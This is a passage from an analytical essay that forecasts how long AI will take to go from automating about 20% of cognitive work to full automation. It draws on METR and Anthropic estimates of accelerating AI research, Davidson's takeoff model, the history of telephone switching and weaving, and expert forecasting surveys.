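The doubling is close to a threshold that Anthropic had already set. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

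METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk. If so, the date of this early milestone is uncertain by only months. A forecaster could start an interval there, but would need an estimate of the time from a doubled pace to full automation. That interval differs from both Davidson's and the one that starts at the Automated Coder.

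### What a doubled pace means for the rest of the interval

If progress stays at its new, faster pace, the remaining time shrinks in proportion to the speedup. From 2020 to 2025, effective compute grew by about 1.03 orders of magnitude a year.

| Pace compared with the earlier trend | Time to cross two OOMs | Time to cross four OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.3 times | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |
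| 2 times | 1 year | 1.9 years |
| 3 times | 8 months | 1.3 years |

The length of the interval thus varies by more than a factor of two across the range METR considers plausible. These times also rest on the assumption that one company's progress on well-defined tasks matches progress on cognitive work in general. They already include AI's current help, so a forecaster should add only the effect of any additional help.

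A doubled pace is harder to sustain than it sounds because, with diminishing returns, AI's contribution has to keep increasing to maintain it.

Cotra estimates that researchers must already be improving algorithms about two to three times as fast as they used to. AI's help raises algorithmic efficiency, but training compute grows no faster than before, so algorithms have to account for the whole speedup. The trend figures for 2020 to 2025 give a similar result. Physical compute contributed 0.56 OOMs a year and algorithms 0.48, so doubling the total rate through algorithms alone requires them to improve 3.2 times as fast.

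Researchers also need experiments, and if labour and computing power matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms:

2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra arrives at about 10 after allowing for the easy ideas that researchers have already used up. Anthropic's staff reported 12 in informal polls. Cotra writes that if such a speed-up compounds as models improve, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

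#### From the speed-up back to a share of tasks

A forecaster might hope to work out from the speed-up how much research AI already does. METR's central figures suggest that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. The minimum and maximum speed-up formulas then give very different shares:

| Assumption | Share of AI research that AI does |
|---|---|
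| AI speeds up all sources of progress, maximum formula | 16% |
| AI speeds up all sources of progress, minimum formula | 41% |
| AI speeds up only algorithms, minimum formula | 60% |
| As above, with experiments as a bottleneck (ρ = −0.2) | 87% |

If the lowest share is right, unlimited AI labour on a few tasks is already very valuable, so each further task that AI takes over will speed up research a great deal. If the highest is right, AI has taken over most of the work for a modest gain. The speed-up of 1.7 is compatible with both, and Anthropic's own figure of 26% lies between them. The speed-up is therefore much better evidence that the interval for AI research has begun than of how much of it remains.

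### Other explanations for the acceleration

Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but later came to think that AI explains much less of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but it did not rule out faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. A company has reason to give researchers more compute when AI makes them more productive. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute makes overall progress about 1.24 times as fast, even if AI's help stays the same.

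He also doubts the productivity polls. In the same model, if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to keep its best models. He suspects few of its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount to avoid going back from current models to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

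This is a better survey question than asking people for a multiple, because it makes them consider what they would lose. But it compares current models with GPT-5.2, which already helped researchers, so it leaves out some of AI's total contribution. It also concerns a different company.

Tadepalli's two explanations together don't reach METR's central estimate:

1.24 × 1.11 ≈ 1.4

That is near the bottom of METR's plausible range and happens to match the figure METR gets when it includes other companies' models. He expects AI's contribution to be somewhat higher than the OpenAI survey implies. His argument is stronger against the 80% figure than against the claim that Anthropic is progressing faster at all.

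The cause of the acceleration affects whether it can compound. AI that speeds up research can help build AI that speeds it up more. Extra experiment compute has to come from buying chips or taking them from other uses, so it can't keep growing faster than the chip supply for long. If experiment compute explains half of the acceleration, a forecaster should expect less of it to compound than if AI explained all of it.

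Google DeepMind's recent progress is another reason for doubt. Tadepalli argues that if better internal models were decisive, DeepMind shouldn't have caught up with weaker ones, yet its newest public models now compete with the leaders' models. He concedes that Anthropic and OpenAI may still be ahead internally. Even if they are, a forecast for the whole field shouldn't simply use the fastest company's pace.

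### The work that remains

The extrapolations all assume that the remaining work is harder than what AI has already taken over, but not fundamentally different. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But if the chasm is real, rapid progress on verifiable tasks is little evidence of progress on open-ended ones.

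Most of the measurements cover verifiable tasks. METR's doubling applies to well-defined tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe the projects in the Remote Labor Index as relatively self-contained, and conclude that high scores wouldn't show that AI can automate digital professions from end to end. The index supplies a finished brief, whereas a freelancer also has to find clients, agree with them on what they want, and adapt when they change their minds.

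Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index, and that none met its standard for an employee. Epoch is only one employer, and its work is demanding, but the result shows that a model can have a record capability score and succeed on 41% of freelance projects yet still fail as a general replacement for staff.

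The Remote Labor Index suggests that the tasks AI still can't do differ in kind from those it can. AI's success rate doesn't fall as projects take people longer. The Center for AI Safety found that AI finishes some long jobs in minutes but still fails at short ones such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game. Progress on longer tasks therefore might not enable AI to do the tasks it now fails at.

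In research, people's main remaining job is choosing which problems to work on. Anthropic acknowledges that this may matter most, and that today's training methods may never produce good judgement. It first replies that AI rarely advances through great insights, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. By the minimum formula, research could go at least 20 times as fast if people spent all their time on the last 5% of the work and experiments didn't hold it back.

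This is a good argument that research will speed up, but not that AI will ever do all of it. A forecaster who accepts only this reply should expect rapid progress with a few people still in charge of research, and could leave the date for full automation open.

Anthropic's second reply is that judgement is improving too. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed different models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The rise between models is more meaningful, although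 AI judged this test as well.

Claude has also run an AI safety research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, costing about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The project is evidence that AI can do more than carry out other people's experiments, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI can choose a problem whose answer nobody knows how to score.

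Better tests of such work may be slow to arrive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Existing data can't rule out that humans will always lead some of the work. Suppose Claude's leading share follows a logistic curve that levels off at 95% instead of 100%. If we fit this curve to the same February and August figures, it gives about 73% in early December 2026, compared with 76% for the curve that levels off at 100%. A three-point error in the ratings would hide the difference, and the two curves separate clearly only once Claude leads around 90% of the work.

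## Checking the interval against past automation and expert surveys

Davidson's three-year interval and the AI Futures Project's shorter ones come from models. A forecaster can compare them with how long earlier kinds of work took to automate, and with how long AI researchers and professional forecasters expect full automation to take. Most of this evidence suggests decades. Comparing intervals with the same start and end points removes only some of the disagreement.

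### Telephone switching

Early telephone operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this in 1889. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, traced what happened next at AT&T, which ran most of the US network:

| Year | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Strowger invents automatic switching |
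| 1919 | AT&T installs its first dial telephones |
| 1930 | 32% of AT&T's telephones are on dial |
| 1940 | 60% are on dial |
| 1978 | AT&T converts its last manual exchange |

Development took most of the first 30 years. AT&T was testing automatic equipment in the early 1900s, but it took more than another decade for the machines to match human operators for speed and accuracy. Adoption took the remaining 59 years, including 48 to go from about a third of telephones to all of them. In 1940, a witness warned Congress that service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized" within a few years, but this took another 38 years.

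The two curves used earlier for AI's share of work give very different dates here. A straight line through the 1930 and 1940 figures reaches 100% in 1954, while a logistic curve reaches 99% in 1976. The last exchange, automated in 1978, served an island of about 2,000 people, so AT&T must have passed 99% before then, and the logistic curve's date is probably somewhat late. But the straight line's date for full automation is 24 years too early.

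Feigenbaum and Gross explain the delay partly by how closely switching was tied to the rest of the business. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know a number. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't do with a dial until AT&T put letters next to the digits. Much of the later delay was in small towns. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so machines saved far more in big cities. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

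Under Davidson's definition, AI can readily do a task only if using it would be profitable. In 1917, AT&T recommended automatic switching only for large cities, so nobody could readily automate a small town's switchboard, even though the machine existed. Capability by this definition therefore kept growing after the first 30 years, and some of the 59 years count as capability growth rather than adoption.

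AT&T's monopoly doesn't seem to explain the slow pace. State postal services ran the telephones in Britain and Australia, yet the time between the first automatic exchange and the closing of the last manual one was 64 years in Britain and 79 in Australia. Even a fully dial network didn't fully automate the operator's job. Converting a city to dial cut its operators by less than half, because people still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

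### Weaving

Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, when demand for hand weavers was rising. Factory spinning was producing large amounts of cheap yarn, and Allen (2017) explains in *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that more weavers were needed to turn it into cloth. According to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), a smaller number of power-loom workers later displaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers in a few decades.

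Those workers still had to tend the machines, so the labour needed per yard of cloth kept falling long after the hand weavers had gone. Output per worker-hour rose about 50-fold between 1800 and 1900, so a yard of cloth needed only 2% as much labour in 1900 as in 1800. If that growth was steady, the labour saving reached 20% in 1806, 90% in 1859 and 98% in 1900. By this measure, going from 20% to 98% took 94 years, and the last eight percentage points took more than 40 of those years. The true interval was probably shorter, since few power looms were running in 1806.

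Invention and adoption are even harder to separate in weaving than in telephone switching. In *More Machines or Better Machines?*, Bessen (2008) found that much of the labour saving came from knowledge and skills that weavers acquired, not from inventions. Mills had to adopt the looms before anyone could learn to run them with so little labour. The same could happen with AI if it can learn the last tasks in a job only from experience in real workplaces. Slow deployment would then delay AI's abilities as well as its use, and a model that treats the two separately would underestimate the interval.

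Looms and telephone switches could not help design their successors. Automating one stage could still encourage inventors to automate the next, as when cheap yarn made weavers scarce, but this worked through wages and took decades. The historical intervals are therefore more comparable to the 12 years that Davidson's simulation gives without AI's help than to the three years it gives with that help, though they are still several times longer than 12 years. Much of the remaining difference comes from building factories and exchanges, which AI doesn't need for each new customer, though it does need chips and power.

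### AI's record on single tasks

AI's own history avoids some of these problems, because researchers can measure how well a chess program plays before it has any customers. The research group AI Impacts (2020) measured how long AI took to cross the range of human performance in several tasks. A more recent case is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The best score on its hardest level, Tier 4, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

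| Task | Range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Image recognition | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% to 97.6% of problems | 14 months |

The times fall steeply down the table, but the ranges they cover shrink too. A beginner would score zero on Tier 4, whose problems are hard even for professional mathematicians, so the 14 months cover only the top of the human range. Epoch AI also revised the problem set between the two scores. The image recognition figure leaves out the even longer time AI took to reach the level of an untrained person, which AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates at over 14 years.

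Faster growth in computing explains part of the remaining difference. Suppose that during the chess era developers' budgets stayed the same and computing power per dollar doubled every two years. Fifty years would then bring 25 doublings, or 7.5 OOMs:

7.5 OOMs ÷ 1.03 OOMs a year ≈ 7 years

At the recent growth rate of effective compute, the same distance would take about seven years, and the 30 years in Go would shrink to a little over four. These figures are too low, because better algorithms surely contributed much of the progress too. But they show why a forecaster shouldn't assume the interval will last as many years as it did when effective compute grew several times more slowly.

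Single tasks also leave out most of what makes the interval long. AI surpassed the best Go players by 2017, yet in November 2026 the best agent still failed on more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. That gap of nine years is already longer than some of the crossings in the table. It isn't an interval in Davidson's sense, because Go is far less than 20% of cognitive work, but it supports the reviewer's objection that progress within one field is weak evidence of the distance between fields. The 14 months on Tier 4 therefore suggest that a three-year interval for all cognitive work is possible, but not that it is likely.

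### A survey that asked about shares of work

Most surveys cover only one end of the interval. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) came closer to measuring the interval itself. It surveyed people who had attended AI conferences in 2018 about what share of human tasks AI could feasibly automate at that time, in five years and in ten. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), the respondents also gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% of them within 50.

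| Year | Share of human tasks AI could automate |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 21.5% |
| 2023 | 40% |
| 2028 | 60% |
| 2043 | 90% |
| 2068 | 99% |

By these answers, the interval from about 20% to 99% automation is 50 years, more than 16 times Davidson's median. Going from 90% to 99% takes half of that time.

In the respondents' answers, the share left to people falls from 78.5% in 2018 to 10% in 2043, halving about every 8.4 years, and then to 1% in 2068, halving every 7.5 years. This curve looks much like the long tail described earlier, in which every OOM of effective compute halves the work that AI can't do. If that relationship held and effective compute kept growing at 1.03 OOMs a year, the share would halve about every year instead of every eight. So the respondents disagree with Davidson mostly about pace. Their answers also imply that AI does little to speed up its own development, since the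 halving time barely shortens in 50 years.

Part of the gap comes from the starting point. The respondents said 21.5% of human tasks were feasible to automate in 2018, while Davidson's crude extrapolation five years later began at 1% of cognitive tasks. "Feasible to automate" must have meant something looser to them than "readily automate" does to him. His interval would therefore start well after theirs, perhaps when they expected 60% of tasks to be feasible to automate. But they expected it to take another 40 years to get from 60% to 99%, so the definitions can't account for most of the difference.

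The table also combines two kinds of answer. The figures for 2018 to 2028 are medians of single guesses, while the later dates are years by which respondents saw a 50% chance of the outcome. The exact halving times therefore mean little, but no reasonable adjustment would bring them to one year.

### Every task and every occupation

The largest surveys of AI researchers seem to be even stronger evidence against a short interval. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the survey called full automation of labour, only by 2116, 69 years later.

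The 69 years between those dates can't be a correct estimate of how long the last part of automation takes. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation, apart perhaps from some work in combining the tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment, which they think full automation of labour requires. But the question was about when such machines *could be built*, and respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. Many may have thought about adoption anyway, or found it harder to imagine a machine surgeon than a machine that does each of a surgeon's tasks.

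The first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found a large gap. Its 352 respondents put full automation of labour 122 years away, much later than machines that do every task better than human workers. But the gap shrank from 104 years to 69 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as the date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. A real technological interval is unlikely to shrink by a third in a little over a year.

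Smaller changes in wording also matter. Some respondents give the year by which they see, say, a 50% chance, while others give the chance they see by a stated year. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing can move a date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which is several times Davidson's whole interval. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and analysts then have to choose a curve to fit to them and a way of combining the curves. A median as distant as 2116 depends heavily on those choices.

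The early part of the distribution is easier to reconcile with the models. In 2023, AI researchers gave a 10% chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2037. A forecast that AI will reach 20% of cognitive work around 2030 and full automation a few years later is therefore in the range they thought possible but unlikely.

### Forecasting panels in 2026

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. The institute asked its panel of AI experts, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) about AI that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists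 would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050, while superforecasters expected it in 2047.

The overall even-odds date is later than 2050, because the experts' 50% estimate for that year is conditional on the AI arriving eventually. With an 80% chance of arrival, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The experts put the conditional probability at 75% by 2065, so a straight line between their two dates gives about 2057.

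The panel asked about an earlier milestone, though not about AI that can do 20% of the work. The median expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of at least eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. For both groups, the later milestone comes about 20 years after that. This gap matches the 90th percentile of Davidson's adjusted range, so the typical panelist expects roughly what Davidson considers a slow outcome.

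The difference between two median dates isn't the median interval, though, and AI may complete a long coding task well before it can do 20% of all cognitive work. Most panelists also have to agree that the AI exists, which could take a year or more after it does. Accounting for these points might shorten the panel's implied interval to 10 or 15 years, but hardly to three.

Another group expects a much earlier endpoint. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its previous yearly survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Epoch AI describes them as, roughly, junior AI professionals of a kind common in the AI safety community. People who think AI will advance quickly are more likely to join such a survey, so the median doesn't represent the field.

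#### Workers' expectations for their own jobs

People who do a job know its awkward parts better than a forecaster does, and researchers have begun to survey them. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports a 2026 survey of about 9,700 users of Anthropic's Claude. Of these users, 33% thought AI could already handle 30% to 60% of their tasks, 14% thought 60% to 90%, and about 4% thought it could do their entire job. The title overstates the result, since about half of the users chose 30% or more.

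Expectations for the next few years differ greatly by employer. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and US workers how much of their present jobs AI could do by 2030. More than half of the staff answered 80% or more, but only 5% of the workers did. The staff may be better informed because they see newer models, or they may overestimate their own product. Their work is also unusually easy for AI because so much of it is coding. Both groups could be right about their own jobs, in which case an interval measured inside an AI company would end long before the one for the whole economy.

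Surveys about employment are less useful here. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* between October 2025 and February 2026 expected most people who work now to go on working even if AI advances rapidly. In that scenario, their median forecast was that the share of US adults in the labour force would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. This could mean that they doubt AI will be able to do everything, or that they expect people to find work anyway, and their answers don't show which.

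### How these forecasters have done

Recent forecasts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The panel had expected AI to reach a three-hour time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

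Todd's forecasts as a panel member give a rough idea of how much this could affect an interval. In August 2025, he expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, about five years later, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 94% in 13 months. If the panel's implied 20 years were too long by the same factor of four to five, the interval would be four or five years, close to Davidson's median.

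That correction is probably too large. AI has advanced fastest in fields like mathematics, where a computer or an expert can check the answers. The panel was much more accurate about how far AI would spread. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Forecasters were also right not to expect large effects on economic output or employment so soon. Participants in the AI Futures Project's survey, who expect full capability by 2030, predicted the 2025 benchmarks about right. That counts in their favour, but it covers only one year.

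A forecaster can reasonably shorten the intervals that these surveys imply, and should discount the surveys from before 2024 most heavily, because their respondents hadn't seen AI do much research or coding. The long tail is harder to discount, because the last part of the work took decades to automate in telephone switching and weaving, and the 2018 conference attendees expected the same of AI. None of the forecasts that proved too slow were about that last part, so their errors are little reason to think it will go quickly.

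## Joining the interval to an early-milestone forecast

Adding an interval to the forecast date of an early milestone gives a date for full automation. A longer interval can make full automation later or earlier, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed. An interval from one model can also be wrong for an early-milestone date from another.

### Fixing the early date

If a forecaster expects 20%-AI at the start of 2028, lengthening the interval from three years to six moves full automation from the start of 2031 to the start of 2034. If effective compute grows at the same rate in both cases, the longer interval means AI has more OOMs to cross after 2028, so the training requirement for full automation must be higher than the forecaster had thought. This calculation is therefore right when the new evidence is about the hardest tasks, for example if AI keeps failing at work that people expected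 it to have mastered by now.

### Fixing the training requirement

Davidson's simulation starts from the training requirement for full automation and uses the gap to calculate the requirement for 20%-AI. If the full-automation requirement stays at 10^36 effective FLOP, widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to six lowers the 20%-AI requirement from 10^32 to 10^30. AI then starts helping with research sooner, so developers reach 10^36 earlier.

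For example, suppose the requirement is eight OOMs above the largest training run at the start of 2027, and effective compute grows by one OOM a year until AI reaches 20% automation. After that, AI's help cuts the remaining time to 40% of what it would have been, as in the minimum speed-up formula.

| Gap | 20%-AI | Interval | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | Start of 2033 | 0.8 years | October 2033 |
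| 4 OOMs | Start of 2031 | 1.6 years | August 2032 |
| 6 OOMs | Start of 2029 | 2.4 years | May 2031 |

The longest interval goes with the earliest full automation. Each extra year of interval brings full automation forward by a year and a half.

Davidson found the same ratio by trying different settings in his simulation. His rule of thumb, from the blog post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, is that shortening the interval by two years delays full automation by three. This means 20%-AI must arrive five years later, so AI is of little use for longer and then improves very quickly.

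The ratio depends on how much AI helps. If its help makes progress *k* times as fast on average, a year of the interval covers ground that would otherwise have taken *k* years, so

years saved per extra year of interval = *k* − 1

At *k* = 2.5, this gives 1.5. AI's help also shortens the interval by a factor of about 2.5 in Davidson's simulation, so it isn't surprising that his rule matches the simple example.

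Davidson concludes from the trade-off that avoiding full automation before 2060 probably requires both a high training requirement and a narrow gap. If the requirement is high but the gap is wide, useful AI arrives early enough to speed up the remaining progress toward full automation.

This trade-off doesn't help a forecaster who starts from a date for 20%-AI, because that date already fixes when AI starts helping. It also stops mattering once the early milestone has passed. Anthropic's AI research has probably reached the 20% mark, so if the remaining work is harder than expected, full automation of that research can only come later.

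### The comparison with Bio Anchors

Davidson compared his dates with those of Bio Anchors for three training requirements:

| Training requirement | Gap | Bio Anchors | Davidson's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 3 OOMs | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10^36 FLOP | 4 OOMs | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10^39 FLOP | 6 OOMs | 2062 | 2050 | 12 years |

(He gives the last difference as eight years, which doesn't match the dates.)

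He attributes about six years of the shift to AI's help and about two to faster growth in spending on training. Other parts of the model push the dates back a little. The true difference is larger than the table shows, because the Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, an easier milestone than AI that can readily automate all cognitive tasks.

The last two rows of the table suggest how much the gap matters. Raising the requirement 1,000-fold adds 12 years in Bio Anchors but only six in Davidson's model, where the wider gap lets AI help with more of the progress needed. The table doesn't isolate the gap's effect, though, because the requirement also changes in every row.

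### Criticism of the trade-off

A critical post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, begins with another odd result. If a user of Davidson's model makes full automation harder but leaves 20%-AI just as hard, AI reaches 6% of tasks *earlier*. This affects the whole forecast because Davidson assumes that investment takes off at 6%.

The critic found the cause in the model's code. One formula spaces out all the levels of automation in proportion to the gap, including those below 20%:

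| Share of tasks | 10^36 requirement, 4-OOM gap | 10^39 requirement, 7-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

Moving from the first column of requirements to the second makes the 6% mark arrive about two and a half years earlier, even though there is no new information about easy tasks. A user who fixes the early milestone fixes only its level of compute, so the extra investment can still change its date. When the critic rewrote the formula to hold the easy tasks fixed, the interval in the second case rose from 8.6 years to 11.

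The formula matters for short intervals too. Suppose 20%-AI still takes 10^32 effective FLOP, but a trick then makes it capable of everything. Compared with Davidson's best guess, this brings full automation forward by a little over a year in his version of the formula and by 3.4 years in the critic's. In Davidson's version, closing the gap above 20% also makes the easiest tasks harder to automate, which delays the investment.

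Commenting on a draft of the post, Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched above 20%, they are probably bunched below it as well. That is reasonable if the gap is narrow because tasks in general differ little in difficulty, but less convincing if the last tasks are hard for a reason of their own, such as needing long training by trial and error. The formula also makes the whole range below 20% only half as wide as the gap, while Davidson expects going from 1% to 20% to take at least roughly as many OOMs as going from 20% to 100%.

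More broadly, the critic objects that the trade-off holds in the model only because a user can change the gap while leaving everything else fixed. In reality, whatever widens the gap may also weaken AI's help. If the later tasks are hard to automate, for instance, AI's work on the easy ones may be a poor substitute for the remaining human work. The critic widened the gap from four to seven OOMs, made tasks harder to substitute for one another, and removed the option of using more run-time compute to make up for a smaller training run. With the same training requirement, full automation then arrived later, and the interval between 20%-AI and full automation was longer.

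The simple example above can give the same result. If the gap widens from four to six OOMs but AI's help falls from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold, 20%-AI still arrives two years earlier, at the start of 2029. But the interval grows from 1.6 to four years, so full automation is delayed from August 2032 to the start of 2033.

This objection is correct, and it limits how far Davidson's rule applies. Earlier useful AI tends to bring full automation forward, but a forecaster who lengthens the interval because of bottlenecks should also lower the speed-up. A shortage of data could also cause a long interval without a high compute requirement, contrary to Davidson's suggestion that an interval of more than ten years requires AI that is very hard to train.

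### Why an interval doesn't fit every early date

Many forecasts of full automation add an interval from one model to an early date from another. The milestones may not match, even if both forecasters use the same words. As Mowshowitz points out, "timelines" can refer to when AI gains a particular ability, when it affects the physical world, or when people can no longer change the outcome.

Old forecasts are especially easy to misread in this way. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists 2030 as Kokotajlo's median in November 2020. He originally gave a 50% chance that "the point of no return" would come by 2030. That point could come before or after AI outdoes experts at everything, so 2030 does not clearly mark either the start or the end of an interval.

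Growth rates can clash as well. Suppose 20%-AI is two OOMs away at the start of 2027 and full automation is another four beyond it, with no help from AI:

| Growth of effective compute | 20%-AI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM a year throughout | 2029 | 2033 |
| 0.5 OOMs a year throughout | 2031 | 2039 |
| 1 OOM a year, then 0.5 | 2029 | 2037 |

If a forecaster bases the early date on recent trends and adds an interval based on Davidson's 2023 growth rates, the result is roughly the last row. The forecaster is then assuming, usually unintentionally, that growth halves in the year AI reaches 20%.

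An early date also tends to go with a short interval when both come from a low training requirement. Davidson ran his simulation with two sets of requirements:

| Median training requirement | Median date of full automation | Median interval | 90th percentile of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10^36 FLOP | 2043 | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| About 10^31 FLOP | 2033 | 1.7 years | 6.1 years |

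Someone who expects 20%-AI soon because they think AI is easy to train should use the second interval. The medians differ by only 1.2 years, but the 90th percentile falls by half. In Davidson's own adjusted forecast, the lower requirements raise the chance of an interval under three years from 50% to about 70%.

A lower requirement brings full automation closer and also limits how wide the gap can be. This is consistent with the earlier trade-off, in which a short interval meant later full automation, because that trade-off held the requirement fixed.

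Forecasters also adjust the output of their own models, sometimes in opposite directions for different milestones. In January 2026, Lifland's forecast for AC was about a year and a half later than his model's, but his forecast for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier. Adding the model's interval to his AC date would therefore give a TED-AI date about three years later than his own.

Combining two people's forecasts is just as risky, because the person who expects AC sooner doesn't always expect a shorter interval. A LessWrong commenter on the AI Futures Project's first update of 2026 was close to Lifland on both milestones, but expected AC somewhat sooner and TED-AI somewhat later.

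### Adding two uncertain numbers

Even when the milestones and assumptions match, the median date plus the median interval usually isn't the median date of full automation. Suppose the early milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2027, 2028 or 2032, and the interval is equally likely to be one, two or six years. The medians add up to 2030, but the actual median depends on how the two are linked:

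| Link between the early date and the interval | Possible dates of full automation | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Early dates go with short intervals | 2028, 2030, 2038 | 2030 |
| No link | Nine combinations from 2028 to 2038 | 2033 |
| Early dates go with long intervals | 2030, 2033, 2033 | 2033 |

If the early-milestone date and the interval are independent, their long upper tails make the median date for full automation three years later than the sum of their medians. Adding the 10th percentiles together and the 90th percentiles together gives the right range only if a later milestone always comes with a longer interval, as in the first row. Otherwise, the range is usually too wide.

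The best way to avoid this problem is to keep the two dates from each simulation together. Halstead did this for his August forecast, as the AI Futures Project describes. His model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. To adjust his TED-AI forecast accordingly, he gave more weight to the simulations with a late AC. Each simulation kept its own interval, except where he separately limited very long and very short ones. If the simulations with a late AC also tend to have long intervals, his TED-AI forecast moves later by more than his AC forecast does. Adding a fixed number of years to the AC forecast would miss this difference.

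### November 2027 plus 18 months

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a fixed 18 months for the time from AC to TED-AI. Adding this to Kokotajlo's August 2026 median for AC gives

November 2027 + 18 months = May 2029

Kokotajlo also forecast TED-AI directly. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August update, his median was November 2028, six months earlier than the sum.

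The long tails can't explain this difference, since they normally make the true median later than the sum of the medians. Kokotajlo must have expected an interval shorter than 18 months, probably less than a year in the typical case. He had deliberately shortened the interval his model gave.

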